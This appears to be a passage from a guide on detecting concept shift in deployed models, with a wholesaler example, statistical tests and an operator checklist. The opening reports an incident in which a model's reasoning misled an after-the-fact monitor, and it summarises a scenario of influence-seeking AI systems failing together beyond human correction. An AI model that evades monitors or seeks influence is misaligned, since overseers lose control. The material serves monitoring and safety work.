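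A monitor that relies on an agent's own account of its situation can inherit the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Many systems failing together

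A shortage of gloves would affect every wholesaler, and many of them might use similar agents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a much larger version of this danger in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the essay's second part, training produces some systems that seek influence because influence helps them do well. People correct the systems' small failures, so no medium-sized failure serves as a warning. Meanwhile, society hands over so much to automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack puts these systems in unfamiliar conditions just when people depend on them most. One failure leads to another, and afterwards people can no longer correct the systems.

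The steps have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training can instil a goal other than the intended one | Yes, in games such as CoinRun |
| Some systems seek influence for its own sake | None from these experiments; Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents |
| Correcting small failures removes the warnings of larger ones | Mixed; Anthropic added tests after its incidents, but the incidents were themselves public warnings |
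| Society comes to depend on automation beyond recovery | A forecast that no experiment here tests |
| Changed circumstances make many systems fail at once | Partial; all seven models in Singh and colleagues' tests did worse, though by different amounts |
| People cannot regain control afterwards | None from these experiments |

Systems can fail together without seeking influence, because a shared hidden context is enough. Suppose three wholesalers use separate agents. Each makes a serious mistake on 1% of normal days and 60% of crisis days, and 2% of days are crisis days. Averaged over all days, each agent fails 2.18% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on the same day about once in 97,000 days. But they share the crisis:

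0.02 × 0.60³ + 0.98 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0043

This is about once every 231 days. An operator who tested the agents only on normal days would find three reliable systems that almost never failed together.

The same arithmetic applies when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Dung and Mai argue that several layers of protection against unsafe AI work only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. Buying agents from different developers may help, as the chatbots' different answers about Maduro suggest, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will fail differently. The 20 models that knew about Vietnam's reform came from several developers, and most of them still gave the old province.

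## Adding context and checked outcomes to make the change visible

The form for a routine order is the same whether the port is open or closed, so the wholesaler needs another source of warning. It can look up outside facts, such as the port's status, or check whether orders arrive on time. Most operators should start with outside facts, which usually take less work to get and can come before the first late delivery. However, these facts help only with causes that someone thought to look up. Checking outcomes also reveals causes that nobody imagined, but it takes more work and the results arrive after some of the harm.

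### Totals, timing and outside indicators

The easiest context to add comes from data the operator already has. Software that scores orders one at a time can also record how many arrive each day, how often each customer orders and how many complaints come in. Totals like these would have revealed the bank runs of March 2023, but they would not reveal a port closure on the first day, because customers would not have reacted yet.

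For that, the wholesaler needs indicators of the hidden context, such as port notices, carriers' quoted delivery times and suppliers' stock levels. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that uses information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and outcomes. In the paper's example, a shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and an input monitor raises an alarm. The shop may have run an advertising campaign for older customers, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have drawn younger customers away, which calls for retraining, or a software fault may have corrupted the data. The engineer can't tell which from the alarm, but the marketing calendar, error logs and news about competitors would help.

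Companies often keep this knowledge in chat messages and personal notes, according to Leest and colleagues, so it does not reach the people who run other models. Writing it down takes little effort, but each indicator the operator watches adds false alarms. If 20 independent indicators each have a 1% false-alarm rate per week, at least one goes off in 18% of normal weeks. The operator should prefer a few indicators tied to conditions that the usual outcome depends on, and decide beforehand what to do when one of them changes.

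### Why a new column may not help the model

If the port never closed in the training years, adding its status to the model's inputs won't help, because the new column contains "open" in every row and no algorithm can learn from it how a closure changes the late rate. A monitor can still use the column to raise an alarm the first time the value changes. A simple rule can then send orders to a person until the wholesaler knows the new late rate.

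Variables that moved only a little in training are more dangerous, because a model can learn something wrong from them. Tan tested this by training models on mortgages made in 2004 and 2005 and then having them rank mortgages from 2007 to 2009 by risk of default. Tan added two economic series, the unemployment rate and the yearly change in house prices, in two ways.

One version supplied the series as ordinary input columns to a model built from decision trees. In the crisis, this lowered the AUROC, the same measure of ranking as in the hospital studies, by 0.002. A decision tree splits cases at thresholds, which must lie within the range of its training data. Unemployment in those data ranged from 4.4% to 5.6%, so the trees had to treat 10% unemployment exactly like 5.6%. They therefore applied to the crisis whatever small pattern they had found in the boom.

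In the other version, the series controlled how the model summarized each borrower's payment history. The summary is a running total in which older months gradually fade:

new summary = a × old summary + c × this month's payment trouble

Here a determines how long trouble continues to matter, and c determines how much new trouble counts. With a = 0.8, a missed payment has 26% of its original weight after six months, and with a = 0.95 it has 74%. Tan let a, c and the level at which trouble starts to count vary smoothly with unemployment and house prices. The model could then treat the same missed payment as more serious in a downturn.

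This raised the AUROC on crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021 with Fannie Mae's data. In a replication planned in advance, with loans from Freddie Mac, a similar government-backed company, the gain was 0.006 to 0.013. The replication figure is the safer guide, and it means the model correctly ordered 6 to 13 more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter.

A smooth formula can fail outside the training range. When Tan replaced the economic series with calendar time, the same design lowered the AUROC by 0.021 in one run and 0.046 in another, because the model had learned a trend in the boom and extended it in the wrong direction. The economic series worked because their relation to payment trouble held during the crisis, but a lender in 2006 could not have known that it would.

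Some variation in the training data was also necessary. When the training loans all came from 2004, the Fannie Mae gain was only 0.004 to 0.009, which Tan attributes to the narrow range of economic conditions in a single year. The result also depended on averaging five models. Of ten models used individually, six clearly improved and three clearly got worse.

Anyone relying on an ordinary validation test would have chosen the wrong version. When Tan mixed loans from all years at random between training and testing, the plain columns raised the AUROC by 0.017, slightly more than the other design did. An operator who adds an economic variable should therefore test it on a bad period that the model has never seen. Even if the ranking improves in that test, the predicted default rates may be wrong, since a lender can rank its borrowers well and still expect only a quarter as many defaults as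 occur.

### Ten checked orders

Outside indicators miss a change when its cause is not on the list, so the operator also needs to check some outcomes. In the order book, the model always predicts "on time". It was wrong on 6.5% of orders before the crisis and is wrong on 43% during it. The wholesaler could follow up ten randomly chosen orders and raise an alarm if the model was wrong on three or more.

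Chance of at least three errors in ten, before the crisis: 2.3%

Chance of at least three errors in ten, during the crisis: 88%

No input monitor can come close with the same ten orders. An input monitor's detection rate is at most its false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance between normal and crisis batches. That distance is awkward to calculate for whole batches, but the KL divergence is easy, because it adds up over independent orders. *Pinsker's inequality* connects the two. The total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence:

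d ≤ √(KL / 2)

One order form contributes a divergence of 0.0122, so ten contribute 0.122:

d ≤ √(0.122 / 2) ≈ 0.247

An input monitor with a 2.3% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the crisis at most 2.3% + 24.7% = 27% of the time. This limit is generous, since the best possible test on ten forms, which counts the bulk orders, detects the crisis only about 7% of the time. Order forms take no extra work to collect, so a real monitor would use hundreds of them and eventually detect the extra bulk orders, but the operator would still not know that deliveries were late.

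Ten checks are enough only because this crisis is severe. If the error rate rose from 6.5% to 15%, the same alarm would go off 18% of the time. With 100 checks and an alarm at 12 or more errors, the wholesaler would catch the smaller rise 84% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%.

The calculation also assumes that the orders are independent. If one lorry breaks down with three of the ten orders on board, the alarm goes off even though nothing general has changed. Spreading the checks over several days and carriers reduces this problem. Recorded outcomes must also keep the same meaning over time, but payment holidays changed what they meant in the pandemic mortgage data. Where the final outcome takes years, the operator has to check an earlier but weaker sign, such as the first missed payment.

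### Stretching a small number of checks

Checking an outcome can require a doctor, an engineer or a phone call, so researchers have looked for ways to check fewer outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with a second model's guesses for many unchecked cases, and uses the true outcomes to correct the bias in those guesses.

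For instance, suppose that by the second model's guesses, the deployed model is wrong on 30% of 1,000 unchecked orders. On 50 checked orders, the guesses imply an error rate of 28%, but the true rate is 42%. The guesses are 14 points too low there, so the corrected estimate for all orders is

30% + (42% − 28%) = 44%

The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the guesses are, because the checked cases correct their errors. Good guesses make the estimate more precise, so an alarm can come sooner. Bad guesses can add noise, but the method has a setting that gives them less weight.

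That setting matters in a concept shift. A second model trained on old data will predict that routine orders are on time, just as the first one does, so nearly all the evidence must come from the 50 checks. The same applies when one language model grades another, a case Zhang and colleagues tested. They point out that methods using predictions alone need assumptions about the deployed model's accuracy that are hard to validate. Those assumptions are most likely to fail in a crisis.

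Another way to save work is to choose carefully which cases to label. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) developed CDSeer with the telecoms company Ericsson and describe it in *Time to Retrain?*. CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters of similar cases. An expert labels one case from each cluster and may swap it for another in the same cluster that is easier to judge. The software spreads these labels to neighbouring cases and trains an "inspector" model on the result. CDSeer raises an alarm when the inspector's predictions start to differ more often from the deployed model's.

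Ericsson's router data contained two pure concept shifts, caused by equipment upgrades. CDSeer found both using labels for 0.6% of the cases, and it raised about two false alarms for every five correct ones. An earlier method, ECHO, needed labels for 48% of the cases and requested them 22,459 times in a month, compared with 80 times for CDSeer.

On other real data, CDSeer was much less reliable:

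| Data | Alarms that were correct | Changes found | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers | 71% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Electricity prices | 30% | 73% | 0.6% |
| Rainfall | 15% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Failed jobs on Google's computers | 18% | 36% | 0.8% |

Nobody knows when the real changes happened in the last three datasets. Pham and colleagues used the alarms of a detector with access to every label as the standard, so some of the alarms they counted as false may have marked real changes.

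CDSeer assumes that similar cases have the same outcome. This assumption fits routers better than deliveries. In the crisis, 40% of routine orders arrive late, although their forms are identical to those of the orders that arrive on time. If the expert checks one that arrived on time, the software labels the whole cluster "on time". When outcomes vary this much, the operator should check several cases per cluster and weight the results by cluster size. Letting experts pick easy cases is also risky if the crisis mainly affects the difficult ones.

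### Random checks and triggered checks

In a pure concept shift, the input monitor goes off no more often than usual, so checking outcomes only after an input alarm fails. Many operators prefer this approach, and it does save work when a crisis changes the inputs.

Suppose an input monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, and each alarm leads the wholesaler to check ten orders. A pure concept shift doesn't change the input distribution, so the first alarm after it is a false one, which takes 20 weeks to arrive on average. If the wholesaler instead checks ten random orders every week, it has an 88% chance of catching the crisis in the first week's orders. Weekly checking requires 520 checks a year, compared with about 26 when only alarms trigger them. The wholesaler would do just as well with those 26 checks if it picked the weeks at random, because the alarms are unrelated to the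 shift.

Checking only the cases where the model is unsure has a similar weakness. It would miss routine orders, which account for most of the new errors, because the model is confident about them. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes a compromise that splits incoming cases at random into two streams. The software requests outcomes for uncertain cases in one stream, which are useful for training, and for randomly chosen cases in the other. It uses only the randomly chosen cases to detect change.

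The wholesaler can do something similar by keeping a fixed number of random checks and adding more after an alarm. It should count the two groups separately. Otherwise the measured error rate would rise whenever the operator checked more of the difficult orders.

In medicine, even basic monitoring is uncommon. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose testing first for a change in the data and then, if the test finds one, for a loss of performance. The first stage includes a test that uses outcomes. A hospital that left out this test to save money would never reach the second stage in a pure concept shift, because the inputs would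 not change.

### Testing every week without collecting false alarms

If a wholesaler repeats the ten-order test every week, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per test gives it a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a normal year. One solution is to divide a fixed false-alarm allowance among the tests. If the first test gets half of it, the second a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds the limit. But the tenth test then gets less than a thousandth of the allowance and can detect hardly anything. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that the tests lose much of their power to detect a change even when the shares shrink more slowly.

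The operator first uses old cases to calculate an upper limit, the highest plausible value of the old error rate. After each new checked outcome, software updates a lower limit, the lowest plausible value of the error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. Because the lower limit is designed to hold across the whole monitoring period, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often the operator looks. The method also works when only some outcomes are available or when they arrive late.

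An imaginary bet, like those of a conformal test martingale, shows how such a guarantee is possible. The wholesaler starts with one euro and bets that orders have become late more often. Each late order multiplies the balance by 0.43 / 0.065, or 6.62, and each punctual one multiplies it by 0.57 / 0.935, or 0.61. If the late rate is still 6.5%, the average multiplier is

0.065 × 6.62 + 0.935 × 0.61 ≈ 1

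If the late rate has not changed, the bet gains nothing on average, so the chance that the balance ever reaches 100 euros is at most 1% (Ville's inequality). In the crisis, the balance reaches 100 euros after about ten orders on average. Three late orders among the first five would be enough, since 6.62³ × 0.61² ≈ 108. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, this simple version assumes that the old late rate is known exactly.

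After a quiet period of 20 punctual orders, the balance has shrunk so much that a crisis starting then would take about 29 orders to detect instead of ten. Podkopaev and Ramdas's running average has a related problem, because months of good results dilute the first bad ones. The remedy they describe is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test succeeds, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With a threshold of 100 euros, the wholesaler can expect at least 100 orders before a false alarm, which is only ten weeks at ten checks a week. A threshold of 10,000 euros extends this to at least 19 years but roughly doubles the detection delay, to about two weeks of checks.

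The tolerance prevents alarms when a change is harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set the alarm for a 10-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently set it off, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a test whose expected detection delay is shorter when the model's average loss rises more.

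An alarm about errors does not show whether the inputs or their meaning changed. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) address this by running two betting-based tests side by side. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses the model's errors. Once the inputs have changed, the second test gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so a harmless change in the mix of cases should not trigger it.

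| Bet on inputs | Bet on errors | WATCH's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift; no action needed |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to adjust for |

The last diagnosis is doubtful in a societal crisis, which often changes both the inputs and their meaning. In the order book, WATCH would probably report a concept shift at first, because errors accumulate faster than evidence of extra bulk orders. After several hundred orders, both tests could have raised alarms, and the diagnosis would wrongly change to covariate shift. An operator who sees both alarms should compare error rates for the same kind of input before and after the change.

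Prinster and colleagues compared the speed of WATCH with methods from Podkopaev and Ramdas on artificial concept shifts in three real datasets. The figures are the average number of cases before an alarm:

| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Risk tracking, same guarantee | WATCH, one false alarm per 20,000 cases | Risk tracking, same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
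| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but the gap nearly disappears on two of the datasets when occasional false alarms are acceptable. Both methods received the outcome of every case. A wholesaler that checks ten orders a week would need almost 12 weeks to check 116 cases. WATCH also reacts to any change in the pattern of errors, so an improvement can set it off, whereas risk tracking responds only to increases.

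The false-alarm guarantee for WATCH assumes that a new case can depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The paper's first four versions left out this condition. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample to the original theorem, and they state that it does not affect their experiments. In a crisis that builds from week to week, the order of past cases may well matter.

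### People who see the outcome, and the price of a mistake

A driver who has queued outside a closed port knows about the delay before any delivery is officially late. Warehouse staff, nurses and loan officers often know about problems early too, and they may also know the cause, which a test of error rates can't identify. The operator can ask them each week whether anything routine has stopped working as usual. Asking takes a few minutes, and an answer can justify extra checks the same day.

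Informal reports are uneven, though. People remember striking cases, get used to gradual change and may not know that a model depends on what they have noticed. Dolin and colleagues warn that hospitals which rely on clinicians' sporadic checks may discover a decline only after patients have been harmed. A report is a good reason to investigate, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Reports can also be ignored. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer described the danger in a memo, but it changed nothing. The operator should therefore ask for reports on a fixed schedule, record the answers and name someone who has to respond.

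Costs need a review of their own, because outcome checks do not reveal changed costs. The wholesaler can prepare by working out how expensive a mistake would have to be before its decisions should change. At the old late rates, and with needless warnings at 10 euros each, warning about an order is worthwhile when an unannounced delay costs more than

Bulk orders: 10 × 0.80 / 0.20 = 40 euros

Routine orders: 10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 190 euros

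The normal cost of 30 euros is below both limits. Someone who knows the customers can now review that figure every month and immediately after news of a shortage. The review requires no machine learning and may take less time than checking a single delivery. The estimate could be wrong, however, because the wholesaler may not know which customer is a hospital about to run out. Asking customers how urgent their orders are would help.

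### A procedure for operators and reviewers

A reviewer can test the whole arrangement with a drill in which the operator takes a stored batch of cases, keeps the inputs and changes the outcomes to match a plausible crisis. The outcome monitor should raise an alert, and the input monitor should give the same result as it did on the original batch. If the input monitor's result changes, outcome information has leaked into its data. If neither monitor responds to the change, the operator has no protection against a pure concept shift of that size.

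| Step | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| 1. List the facts that outcomes depend on and the model does not receive | A dated list, with contributions from people who handle the cases |
| 2. Monitor totals, timing and a few outside indicators | The date on which each would have gone off in a past disruption, and the number of false alarms in a normal year |
| 3. Add an indicator to the model only if it varied enough in training | Its range in training next to its range in a plausible crisis, and a test on a bad period left out of training |
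| 4. Check a fixed number of random outcomes, with extra checks after alarms | The smallest rise in errors the random checks would probably catch, the expected delay including the wait for outcomes, and records from quiet weeks |
| 5. Use a test designed for repeated looks | The chance of a false alarm over a year, not per test, and the result of the drill |
| 6. Ask people close to the outcome on a schedule | Their dated answers and what the operator did about them |
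| 7. Review the costs of mistakes separately | The cost at which each decision would change, the latest estimate and who made it |
| 8. Decide in advance who may override or stop the model | A rehearsal, with the time from alarm to action |
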